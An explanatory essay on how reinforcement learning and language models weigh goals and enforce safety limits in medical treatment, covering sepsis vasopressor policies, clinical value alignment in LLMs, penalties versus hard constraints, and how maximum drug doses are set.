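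Cheng and colleagues adapted the method in 2019 to decide when to order blood tests for patients with sepsis or kidney failure. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, the set of Pareto-optimal choices can be no help when the only decision is whether to order a test, since it may contain both answers. To narrow the set, the developer chooses a tolerance for each objective, looser for cost if cost matters little and stricter for whatever is critical. The developer's priorities therefore affect the result again, but they shorten the list of options instead of selecting one. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) uses sets only to offer the clinician treatments that the policy rates as nearly equal.

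### Sepsis and the problem of the reward

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In septic shock, its most dangerous form, doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Sepsis became the favourite test case for reinforcement learning in medicine because doctors must adjust these doses hour by hour with little evidence from trials, and because intensive care units keep detailed records.

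The best-known early system was the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It sorted patients into 750 groups by their condition and recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its reward depended only on survival. Patients died least often when their doctors gave doses close to its recommendations. But doctors adjust doses to how the patient is doing, so the patients whose doses matched may simply have been easier to treat.

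*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports that grouping patients who differ in important ways biases the resulting policy towards doing nothing. It also compared a reward for survival with a reward for immediately correcting the patient's blood pressure and circulation. The short-term reward produced policies closer to what doctors actually did and to the aims of treatment guidelines. It isn't necessarily the better reward, because a patient can still die after a doctor restores their blood pressure. The system sorted doses into accepted, rejected and unobserved ranges instead of recommending a single dose. The unobserved range shows doctors where the records contain no evidence.

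*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that the behaviour of a policy trained on old records depends heavily on the reward, because the policy cannot try a treatment and observe the result. Its method learns the reward from clinicians' notes instead of setting the weights by hand. Notes may capture things that a survival figure leaves out, but they reflect what clinicians thought worth writing down, and patients with septic shock can rarely contribute their own views.

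The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), shows how much can depend on a few weights. In it, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 others. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy used 14 changing measurements, along with fixed facts such as age, to recommend either starting vasopressin or not starting it.

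Its reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examined the point values. A death subtracted 20 points, while a reduction in the norepinephrine dose added 1. The small rewards can recur hour after hour, and 21 of them outweigh the penalty for a death.

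Discounting makes the imbalance worse. OVISS multiplied future rewards by 0.99 for each hour of delay. This setting was meant to favour long-term results, but it reduces a 20-point penalty five days away to about 6 points. A policy could in principle score well by weaning patients off norepinephrine while more of them died, although nothing suggests that the OVISS policy did this. Murray and colleagues recommend retraining the policy with a reward in which the small items can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

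When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave each part of the reward the same weight, the link with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant. This is hard to interpret because equal weights made death count for even less. But it does show that the main result depended on the choice of weights, which no patient or bedside doctor had made.

### What past records cannot settle

The OVISS policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. The policy would typically have started vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors. In hours when a patient's care matched the policy, the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower than when it did not. None of these patients was treated on the policy's advice, so the researchers estimated its effect from doctors' own decisions.

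Off-policy evaluation, the usual method, averages past patients' results, giving more weight to those whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. It works well when the policy and the doctors mostly agree, because otherwise few records carry much weight. If a policy disagrees with doctors on one decision in ten, only about 12% of patients with 20 decisions will have had the recommended treatment throughout. In OVISS, doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the policy also recommended it, but the starting hour matched for only 14% of them.

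Doctors also have reasons that the records don't contain. The OVISS data left out the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control, both of which affect survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain away their result if it raised both the likelihood of following the policy and the risk of death by about 46%, which is not a high threshold in intensive care. The result also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, and when they used a discount factor of 0.95. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, cautioned in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

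A randomised trial has since tested early vasopressin directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated between a strategy of adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1, on the same scale as the OVISS figures, and one of waiting until it reached 0.4. Starting early brought no benefit among 3,959 patients, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026). Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reported that earlier use does not reduce mortality.

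The trial is strong evidence against the learned policy, which mainly recommended starting treatment sooner and more often. The trial compared two fixed thresholds and did not test the policy itself, which might still pick the right moment for each patient, but a policy that treats 87% of patients is hardly selective.

The OVISS reward also left out the harms of vasopressin that worry doctors, such as an irregular heartbeat or loss of blood flow to the fingers or gut. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25. When doctors started it earlier than the protocol allowed, 47.4% of patients developed atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, compared with 13.2% when doctors held vasopressin back against the protocol. The subgroup was small and the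 analysis exploratory, so the result is little more than a reason to measure the harm properly.

In the same study, patients whose doctors followed the hospital's simple protocol died less often than those whose doctors did not (30.6% against 52.6%), and the difference persisted after adjustment. Since following a one-line rule can be associated with such a large difference in a single hospital, lower mortality among patients whose treatment matched a sophisticated policy is weak evidence that the policy is good.

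VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings and takes account of intensive care doctors' preferences. In a group of 283 patients, those whose care more closely resembled its advice had 5.0 more days off the ventilator. In a group of 1,011 at another hospital, the difference was 3.1 days. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that the larger figure comes from the smaller group, and that nobody had assigned patients to treatment guided by VentPilot.

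### A language model as the optimiser

Language models can also search for treatments. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (Yao, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes LEON, a system that does this without further training the language model. The model receives a description of the patient and consults sources such as medical textbooks and databases of drugs and genes. It summarizes what it finds, then proposes 32 treatments. A separate program predicts how well each would work for this patient. The language model receives these scores, comments on what seems to be working, and proposes another batch, up to a total of 2,048 treatments.

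A search this long tends to find treatments that the prediction program overrates. LEON therefore adjusts the scores to favour treatments that resemble those doctors have given in the past, and it gives the scores more weight when the language model keeps proposing the same kind of treatment. These adjustments steer the search as a whole but do not forbid any particular drug or dose.

Yao and colleagues tested LEON on five tasks with 100 patients each: setting a dose of the blood thinner warfarin, choosing HIV drugs, choosing treatments for breast cancer and for lung cancer, and predicting an adverse drug reaction. Its average rank was 1.2 in a comparison with ten other methods. It did best or joint best on every task except predicting the adverse drug reaction, where giving every patient the most common answer worked better.

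For breast cancer, LEON's treatments scored 72 months on the study's outcome measure, compared with 30 for the treatments that patients actually received. A second prediction program, which LEON could not consult during its search, supplied the scores, and no patient took a treatment that LEON proposed. All the other optimisation methods also scored at least 48 months, including several with no medical knowledge. These generic methods appear to beat oncologists by a year and a half or more, most likely because the scoring program gives too high a score to treatments that were rare in its training data. LEON's lead over the other methods is therefore more believable than its lead over the doctors. Yao and colleagues say that LEON is not for direct clinical use.

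LEON also leaves the balancing of goals to someone else. Each task has one outcome to improve, so in the breast cancer task a treatment's score doesn't drop if it is expensive or unpleasant to take. Including those factors would require either a formula that weighs them against time or a menu of options. The language model was a small one from 2024. A better one might search more effectively, but it would still search for treatments that score well on the formula it was given.

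### Whose values a language model applies

Most people who ask a language model about treatment don't give it a formula for weighing the goals. The model still weighs them, but users can't look up how. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, illustrates the problem with the case of a 14-year-old boy who is short but healthy. His growth hormone level is below the usual American cut-off but above the one used in many other countries. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections and a small risk of serious side effects, and he might grow two extra centimetres or none.

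Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the same case in three roles: the boy's doctor, his insurance company and his parents. It argued for the hormone as the doctor and against it as the insurer, according to the editor's note in JournalFeed's *Medical AI*. Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote the review, used a similar case in a 2025 talk about hidden values in medical AI, described in Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025).

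It isn't wrong for a model to argue for the side it has been assigned, as a lawyer would, but it is dangerous if patients don't know which side that is. They may not know, because a hospital or insurer can give the model instructions that patients never see. A model with no assigned role still has a default, which comes from its training text and from the people who rated its answers. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, with the help of only about 40 contractors.

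Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, set out to measure models' defaults, which a few striking answers can't show. They used 50 clinical dilemmas, each offering two medically reasonable choices. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will. Holding him serves his welfare and prevents harm, but violates his autonomy and, by the study's labels, justice. The researchers gave every case ten times to each of 12 language models and once to each of 25 American doctors.

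They then inferred the models' weights from their choices, the reverse of Mrs. Gray's table, where her weights determined which drug came first. If a model keeps picking the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when the other option would do more for her health, the calculation gives autonomy a high weight.

Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer every time, or nearly every time, in a typical case. Answers varied much more among the doctors. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them made the same choice. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors. Paraphrasing a case changed fewer than 9% of the answers from three leading models, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the same question. Reversing the values at stake, for example by changing what the patient wanted, changed 23%.

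A dose calculator should be consistent, but consistency is less desirable where good doctors differ. If 55% of doctors would recommend surgery and 45% would not, a patient who asks several of them will probably hear both views. A model that always recommends surgery gives every patient the majority view, and a second opinion from the same model adds nothing. Its explanation may not help much either. The models usually mentioned considerations on both sides before recommending one option, so their answers could seem more balanced than their choices were.

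Most models' weights fell within the doctors' range, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro gave patient autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. The exact percentages are uncertain, because when other doctors relabelled which values each choice served, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The comparison with doctors changed less, and three of the four outliers remained the furthest from them. The doctors were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, so they may value autonomy more than doctors in general.

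Chandak and colleagues measured broad principles. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, came closer to Mrs. Gray's situation by adding a patient's own words to a case. In one version, the patient said that quality of life mattered more than length. Other statements concerned risk, the burden of treatment, cost, natural remedies and how much say the patient wanted. Four models recommended treatment with and without these statements and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

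When patients stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro each averaged 2.0. A patient who doesn't state her wishes could therefore get noticeably different advice depending on which model her clinic uses.

When the patient stated a preference, all four models acknowledged it every time. Their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (Basu's text also gives 3% to 7%, which does not fit the study's scale.) Statements about risk and about quality versus length of life had the most effect. The direction of the shift matters more than its size, because a patient's wishes should not change the advice much when one treatment is clearly best. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved in the expected direction in every test, Claude's and GPT-5.2's in 75% of tests, and Gemini's in 62.5%.

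Basu also tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive. Telling it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the effect of those values. Telling it to score each treatment on several criteria, much as Mrs. Gray's doctor did, raised the share of shifts in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, but the test was too small to distinguish that increase from chance.

These findings come from one cancer case and one heart case, and they rely on the models' own ratings of their advice. The study is a pilot, and its rankings of particular models deserve little weight, especially since newer versions have been released. It is still worth checking, in any system, whether acknowledged preferences affect the advice, because a patient who reads that the software has considered her wishes can't easily tell whether they changed the advice.

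One proposed remedy is a label like the nutrition panel on food. A group led by Kohane has suggested that clinical AI tools should disclose whether they lean towards saving money, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. In Basu's figures, GPT-5.2's default rating was 4.0 in the heart case and 3.0 in the cancer case. If that difference held up in a larger study, one label for both conditions would mislead at least one group of patients.

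## Why a large penalty is not a prohibition

A developer who wants a learned policy to respect a maximum dose can add a penalty for overdoses to the reward. This takes little work because the training program already searches for the highest reward, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh the penalty.

Suppose software is choosing Mrs. Gray's daily dose of a drug with a safe maximum of 15 mg. It scores each dose by its estimated net benefit (symptom relief minus side effects), giving 15 mg a 42 and 20 mg a 50. The developer then subtracts points for every milligram above 15.

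| Rule | Score for 15 mg | Score for 20 mg | Dose selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 42 | 50 | 20 mg |
| 1 point per excess mg | 42 | 45 | 20 mg |
| 2 points per excess mg | 42 | 40 | 15 mg |
| 2 points per excess mg, with 20 mg overrated by 3 | 42 | 43 | 20 mg |
| 20 mg removed from the options | 42 | none | 15 mg |

Before any penalty, 20 mg scores 8 points higher than 15 mg, but it exceeds the limit by 5 mg, so a penalty of 1.6 points per excess milligram makes the two doses tie. A penalty of 2 points per milligram puts 15 mg ahead by only 2 points, and the software would still choose 20 mg if it overrated that dose by 3 points. If 20 mg is removed from the options, the software selects 15 mg even if it would have given 20 mg a score of 500.

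Overestimates are especially likely above the maximum dose. Doctors seldom prescribe such doses, so the estimates are rough because they rely on records of few patients. As with LEON, searching for the highest score tends to pick options whose scores are too high.

If 20 mg really is worth 50 points to Mrs. Gray, removing that option leaves her 8 points worse off, and a developer who fully trusted the scores would have no reason to remove it. The limit makes sense only if the evidence behind the 15 mg maximum deserves more trust than a program's estimate for one patient.

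### When a penalty is enough

A penalty works as a prohibition if the problem is finite and known, and the penalty is larger than any possible gain. Suppose every net benefit must lie between 0 and 100, and the program keeps its estimates within that range. A flat deduction of 101 points for any dose above 15 mg then ranks every overdose below every permitted dose. Errors in the estimates can't change that, so the developer can either use the penalty or delete the overdoses from the options, whichever is more convenient.

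These conditions often don't hold in treatment. Benefits can recur while the penalty applies once, so a gain of 8 points a day outweighs a single deduction of 101 points after 13 days. The vasopressin policy had a reward of this kind, in which 21 small improvements could cancel out a death. A penalty also counts for less when the harm is unlikely. If the developer subtracts 1,000 points for liver failure and a dose causes it in 0.5% of patients, the average deduction is 5 points, less than the 8 points Mrs. Gray's higher dose gains.

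A penalty of a million points would still outweigh the benefits in most of these calculations, but it causes trouble in training. It overwhelms the other parts of the reward, so the policy learns little about which safe dose is best. Developers therefore tend to rescale the parts to similar sizes, which leaves the penalty no longer much larger than the rest.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, describe a case from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which trained a language model to answer medical questions. The reward combined what the researchers call "rule-based hard constraints" with checklists of clinical knowledge and scores from models of people's preferences. To put these on one scale, the researchers subtracted each score's average before training and divided by its standard deviation. They then clipped the result, for example at 5 in either direction,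 and multiplied it by a weight:

total reward = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₖrₖ

Here *r* is a clipped score and λ is its weight, which changes during training but has a ceiling. The "hard constraint" in this system is therefore a penalty that can subtract only a limited number of points, however serious the breach, and a good enough performance on the other items makes up for the loss.

The weighting includes what Xu and colleagues call a "soft guardrail", meant for rare but fatal errors. It increases a score's weight when the model does badly on that score. But it responds to the average score over a batch of answers and adds nothing once that average reaches 0.5, so one dangerous answer among many good ones may not trigger it.

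The method improved the model. Senior physicians compared answers to 100 hard cases without knowing which version had written them. They found 9 severe errors with the new weighting and 21 with an earlier scheme in which every item contributed equally. Most were factual errors, so the counts don't measure how often the model broke a particular rule.

The model's citations come closer to such a measure. A program checked whether an answer named its sources correctly and in the right format, and the reward went up or down by a point accordingly. Accuracy was 96.4% after 700 training steps and 90.0% after 750. Much of the same check could run on each finished answer and hold back those that fail, which would catch the errors that remained after training. An accuracy of 96% may be good enough for citations, but for a maximum dose it would mean an overdose in one order out of 28.

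### Limiting the average

The usual formal alternative to a penalty is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes treatment as a series of steps, in which the patient's next condition depends on her current condition and the treatment she gets. The constrained version keeps a separate account for breaches:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ d

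E is the average over patients and chance, *r* is the benefit at each of *H* steps, *c* is the score given to a breach, and *d* is the allowance for breaches. For Mrs. Gray's drug, *c* could be 1 for an order above 15 mg and 0 for any other. Once the policy has used up the allowance, extra benefit cannot justify more breaches. The allowance stays the same whether the program overrates 20 mg by 3 points or by 300.

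However, the allowance applies to an average. If the developer lets 1% of orders exceed the maximum, 100 unsafe orders out of 10,000 satisfy the constraint. The best policy will use the whole allowance. If every patient had Mrs. Gray's scores, it would give 20 mg to 1% of them and 15 mg to the rest, which raises the average benefit from 42 to 42.08. If patients differ, it will give the unsafe doses to those with the largest estimated gains, whose estimates are also the most likely to be inflated.

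Setting *d* to 0 turns the limit on the average cost into a ban, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. A policy can meet such a ban on doses by always ordering 15 mg or less, but it can rarely meet one on outcomes such as bleeding, which happen to some patients on any dose.

Training programs commonly enforce the constraint with a penalty that adjusts itself. After each batch of simulated treatment, the program updates the penalty λ:

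λ ← max(0, λ + η(c̄ − d))

Here c̄ is the average cost in the batch and η sets how fast λ changes. The penalty λ rises when breaches exceed the allowance and falls when they are below it. In the example, it would stay near 8 points per unsafe order, where the two doses score equally. The policy commits breaches while λ is still adjusting, and the final λ is fitted to the patients in the training data.

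Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) used *MedGym*, a set of simulated sepsis patients each built from one person's intensive care record, to test whether such limits hold for new patients. A policy makes 20 decisions about oxygen, fluids and vasopressors over 96 hours. At each decision the program counts up to three breaches: too high a vasopressor dose, too little oxygen in the blood, or lactate of at least 4.0 millimoles per litre. The limit was an average of 0.1 breaches per decision, or two per patient.

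The researchers trained policies with and without the limit and tested them on 70 patients. The table gives the average share of time that lactate stayed below 4.0 when decisions came at fixed intervals. PPO and TRPO are standard training methods.

| Training patients | PPO, no limit | PPO, limit | TRPO, no limit | TRPO, limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The test patient's own simulator | 91.1% | 97.7% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
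| A group of similar patients | 89.0% | 89.4% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| All training patients | 89.6% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 89.2% |

The limit clearly helped only when the policy had trained on the simulator of the patient it then treated. No hospital has such a simulator for a newly arrived patient, because building one requires the record of the patient's whole stay. For patients whose simulators were not used in training, the limit made no consistent difference. The averages also don't show that most patients' lactate stayed below 4.0 throughout, while a few who started with high lactate accounted for much of the excess.

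MedGym also contains another kind of limit, which gets much less attention. The program clips every dose to a fixed range, so no policy could give a dose outside it, however badly trained. This limit held equally well for new patients, though that does not show that the range is medically right.

### What "zero violation" promises

A program may break a limit while learning, even if its final policy stays within it. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a program can avoid this while balancing several objectives. Where measurements are poor, their method uses optimistic estimates of benefits and pessimistic estimates of the quantities under constraint. With high probability, every policy it tries meets the constraints, and its shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where *T* is the number of rounds of learning,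 so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

The method has to start from a policy known to be safe and a figure for how close that policy comes to the limit. If only the figure is missing, the method can estimate it cautiously and still avoid violations. If both are missing, it will commit some violations, although their total stays below a fixed amount however long it runs. A safe starting policy is easy to name for a drug dose, such as 10 mg for everyone, but for an outcome such as liver failure, finding one may be the hardest part of the task.

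A policy with "zero violation" can also still make unsafe orders, because Li and colleagues limit only the policy's expected cost. Their proof requires the starting policy's cost to be strictly below the limit, and costs cannot be negative, so the limit must be above zero. If the limit allows 1% of orders to exceed 15 mg, a policy that makes 100 of these unsafe orders in 10,000 counts as having zero violations.

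The proof covers limits on a whole course of treatment and on single steps:

- Cumulative limit: E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ τ
- Stepwise limit: E[c_h] ≤ τ_h for each limited step *h*

A stepwise limit stops the policy from saving up its allowance and spending it all on one day. If a five-day course has a total allowance of 0.05 overdoses per patient, a cumulative limit would let 5% of patients get an overdose on Monday, whereas a stepwise limit could hold each day to 1%. Both are still averages over patients. A limit on every single action has no E in it:

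c(s, a) = 0 for every condition *s* and every action *a* that the policy may take there

This is what a pharmacist would understand by a maximum dose.

### Harm to one patient, and harm between check-ups

An average can also hide harm from a drug that stays within its maximum dose. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with four imaginary patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery for everyone at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30 points, but in half the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery only at the first stage gives 29 points and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

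Their method defines the harm rate as the probability that a patient does worse on the chosen treatment than she would have done on a reference treatment. It subtracts this rate, multiplied by a weight β, from the outcome:

utility = outcome − β × harm rate

Maximising this penalised objective is equivalent to maximising the outcome under a suitable limit on average harm. On data from 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, a policy that ignored harm had an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. Raising β to 7 lowered this rate to between 6.5% and 7.7% and reduced the outcome by 16% to 19%. That trade-off could well be worthwhile, but it doesn't prohibit harm.

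Nobody can observe this kind of harm directly, because each patient takes one treatment and never learns how she would have done on the other. The estimated harm rate therefore depends on an assumption about how closely her two possible outcomes are related, which the records cannot confirm. In the version based on bell curves, any treatment with an uncertain advantage over the reference has a harm rate above zero. A ceiling of zero would therefore keep everyone on the reference treatment, even patients for whom it works poorly, because it counts as harmless by definition.

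Timing creates another gap. A patient can be safe at nine o'clock and again at one, and in danger at eleven. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, limit the probability that she is ever outside the safe range:

Pr(the patient stays in the safe range throughout) ≥ 1 − α

The policy chooses both the treatment and the time of the next check-up. At each check-up, the patient's reading must be below the limit by more than it could plausibly rise before the next check-up. If lactate must stay below 8.5 and could rise by 0.5 an hour, a patient can wait four hours only if the reading is below 6.5. A patient at 7.5 would need another check within two hours.

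The allowed risk of error applies to the whole course of treatment. If that risk is 5% and there are up to eight check-ups, the risk at each check-up can be at most 0.05 ÷ (2 × 8), or about 0.3%, for the proof to hold.

In tests on one simulated sepsis patient, two training methods with safety limits kept lactate in range in 100% and 99.6% of runs when the policy could choose the timing of check-ups, but in only 0.6% and 4.6% when check-ups were evenly spaced. Flexible timing alone was not enough, since two methods without safety limits kept lactate in range in only 25.8% and 3.2% of runs with it. The experiments used one fixed safety margin instead of the changing margin from the theory, so they do not fully test the proof.

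The choice of limit matters as much as the percentages. Under the method that was safe in every run, lactate averaged 6.2, which is within this study's limit of 8.5 but well above the limit of 4.0 that the same lead researchers used in MedGym.

### Removing or correcting the forbidden dose

A limit on every action needs no penalty at all. The program lists the actions allowed for this patient and chooses the best of those:

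choose the *a* in A(s) with the highest score, where A(s) contains only the allowed actions

For Mrs. Gray, A(s) is the set of doses up to 15 mg. Alternatively, the program can let the policy choose any dose a and then replace it with min(a, 15). Either way, every order that passes through the program is within the limit, whatever the policy has learned.

The two methods can still lead to different treatments. Suppose a second drug scores 44 for Mrs. Gray. A policy that chooses before the limit is applied picks 20 mg of the original drug, which scores 50, and the program then cuts the dose to 15 mg, which scores 42. A policy that chooses only among the allowed options picks the second drug, which scores 2 points higher. Cutting the dose afterward also hides information from her doctor. A recommendation of 20 mg might mean that the original drug is not working well for her, and she may need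 a different drug more than a smaller dose of this one.

A program that builds a menu of Pareto-optimal doses also has to remove unsafe doses first. Suppose 15 mg is the best safe dose, and 20 mg is unsafe but at least as good on every listed objective and better on one. If the program builds the menu first, it drops 15 mg because 20 mg scores better on the objectives. It then removes 20 mg as unsafe and has lost the best safe dose. Li and colleagues point out in their work on zero violation that removing unsafe policies from the set of best policies does not necessarily leave the best safe ones.

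Filters also fail in more ordinary ways. They check the order as written, so a wrong body weight or a confusion of units can let an overdose through. A 15 mg limit on single orders also allows two orders of 10 mg each, which total 20 mg.

### When nothing is allowed

Sometimes no option is within the limits. The hospital may stock the drug only as 20 mg and 25 mg tablets that cannot be split, or Mrs. Gray's kidneys may be so weak that no dose is safe for her. A filter then returns an empty list. Software that only advises can report the empty list and leave the decision to the doctor, but software that makes the decision needs a rule for this case, normally escalation. Leaving the order blank can cause harm, because stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous.

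A penalty doesn't remove any option from the list, so the program can still choose one when all of them are unsafe. If the penalty is large enough, the program picks the 20 mg tablet because it breaks the limit by less, and it may not warn anyone that both choices were unsafe.

Constrained training can fail less visibly. A simulated patient who arrives with lactate above 4.0 already exceeds MedGym's limit before the first decision. If no policy can bring average breaches down to the allowance, the penalty weight λ keeps rising. Wang and colleagues divide the combined score in MedGym by 1 + λ, so at λ = 9 the benefit counts for a tenth of its original weight. Training could then produce a policy that does very little to treat the illness and still exceeds the allowance.

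Another approach ranks safety strictly first. The program compares two options on safety and looks at benefit only if they tie:

prefer *a* to *b* if S(a) < S(b), or if S(a) = S(b) and B(a) > B(b)

Here *S* measures how unsafe an option is and *B* is its benefit. This works well if *S* is the number of milligrams above 15. Doses of 10 mg and 15 mg then tie at zero, so the program chooses between them by benefit, and 20 mg loses to both however large its benefit. But if only 20 mg and 25 mg are available, the program picks 20 mg, so a developer who wants to ban doses above 15 mg still needs a separate rule for when to stop.

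Ranking options by *S* first, and using benefit only to break ties, works badly if *S* is the probability of harm, because two options almost never have exactly the same probability. If 10 mg harms 1.0% of patients and 15 mg harms 1.1%, the program chooses 10 mg even if it does far less good. By the same logic it chooses 5 mg over 10 mg, and probably no drug over any drug. Any finite penalty has the advantage in medicine that a large enough benefit can outweigh a small increase in risk. If the penalty is *M* points times the probability of harm, an 8-point benefit outweighs any increase in risk smaller than 8 ÷ *M*.

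### The objection from uncertainty

Philosophers have raised the same difficulty about absolute moral rules. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith consider a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose someone believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person but permissible to kill an attacker. They have to decide whether to shoot without knowing whether the skier intends to cause the avalanche.

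A rule that forbids any act with some chance of killing an innocent person forbids far too much. In medicine, a ban on any chance of serious harm would rule out every operation and nearly every drug. It would often rule out doing nothing, since untreated illness also harms people.

A threshold, such as forbidding treatments with more than a 5% chance of serious harm, is the natural repair, but it can permit each of two acts while forbidding both together. Jackson and Smith show this by adding a second skier. The probability that each skier is innocent may be just below the threshold, so the rule permits each shot, but the probability that at least one is innocent may be above it, so the rule forbids shooting both. Similarly, if two patients each face an independent 3% risk from treatment, the chance of harming at least one is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%. A doctor who applied the 5% threshold to both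 treatments together would have to refuse the second patient because she had treated the first.

Most people would expect the threshold to apply to each patient separately, but that requires explaining why the patient is the right unit. One patient may take a drug every day for years, with a negligible risk each day but a substantial risk in total. Constrained methods also require choosing whether a limit applies to a step, a course of treatment or a whole population.

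This objection is strong against limits on outcomes but much weaker against a limit on the dose ordered. It is uncertain whether 20 mg will damage Mrs. Gray's liver, but a program can check whether an order exceeds 15 mg before anyone acts on it, without estimating a probability or choosing a probability threshold. Ten thousand orders of 15 mg or less for different patients all comply with the limit. Two 10 mg orders for the same patient can exceed a daily maximum, but the program can catch this by adding them up, provided it has a record of both.

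MedGym contains both kinds of limit. The program controlled the orders, so it could enforce its dose ranges on every one, but it could only push lactate in the right direction because lactate also depends on the patient.

The reply moves the uncertainty without removing it. Whoever chose 15 mg had to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit, which is the trade-off the absolute rule was supposed to keep out of the consultation. Some patients will be harmed at 15 mg even though their orders passed the check. The program may also be using an out-of-date weight for Mrs. Gray, and it has no way to detect whether she is taking more of the same drug from another clinic, or taking what was ordered at all.

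The reply applies only partly to legal limits. A program can compare a number of tablets with a statutory maximum much as it compares doses in milligrams. But legality can also depend on why the doctor is prescribing, which is a matter of intention, and then the problem of the skier returns.

For some patients, 20 mg really is worth 50 points. The program can be certain that an order is over the limit, but it cannot determine from that whether the patient is one of them.

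## How maximum doses are set and checked

A maximum like Mrs. Gray's 15 mg is usually set in three steps. The manufacturer proposes a figure based on its trials, and a regulator approves it for the drug's label. A hospital committee then adopts it, changes it or replaces it with separate figures for different patients.

### Where the number comes from

Researchers estimate how many patients each dose helps and how many it harms. As the dose rises, the benefit typically increases quickly and then levels off, while serious harm often stays rare at first and then becomes more common.

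| Daily dose | Patients who get relief | Patients with liver damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mg | 60% | 0.5% |
| 15 mg | 70% | 1% |
| 20 mg | 74% | 4% |
| 25 mg | 75% | 10% |

Raising the dose from 10 mg to 15 mg relieves ten more patients in 100 and damages the liver of one more in 200. Raising it to 20 mg relieves another four in 100 and damages the liver of another three in 100. Of these four doses, 15 mg is the best for anyone who thinks a case of liver damage is between 1.3 and 20 times as bad as a patient going without relief. A committee that thought it was 30 times as bad would choose 10 mg based on the same data.

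Pharmacologists summarise the gap between a drug's toxic and effective doses as the therapeutic index, the dose that is toxic to half of patients divided by the dose that works in half. A high index leaves room for error. Digoxin, a heart drug, has a narrow range, and *Improvement of Adequate Digoxin Dosage* warns that an inappropriate dose can easily cause severe side effects or death. The index is only a rough guide to a maximum dose, because a committee cares more about the dose that is toxic to the first few patients than the dose that is toxic to half.

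A drug's label covers the patients and uses the regulator has approved, which may not include the patient being treated. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki where doctors give most drugs off-label, meaning outside their approved uses. The unit therefore has its own guidelines for every drug.

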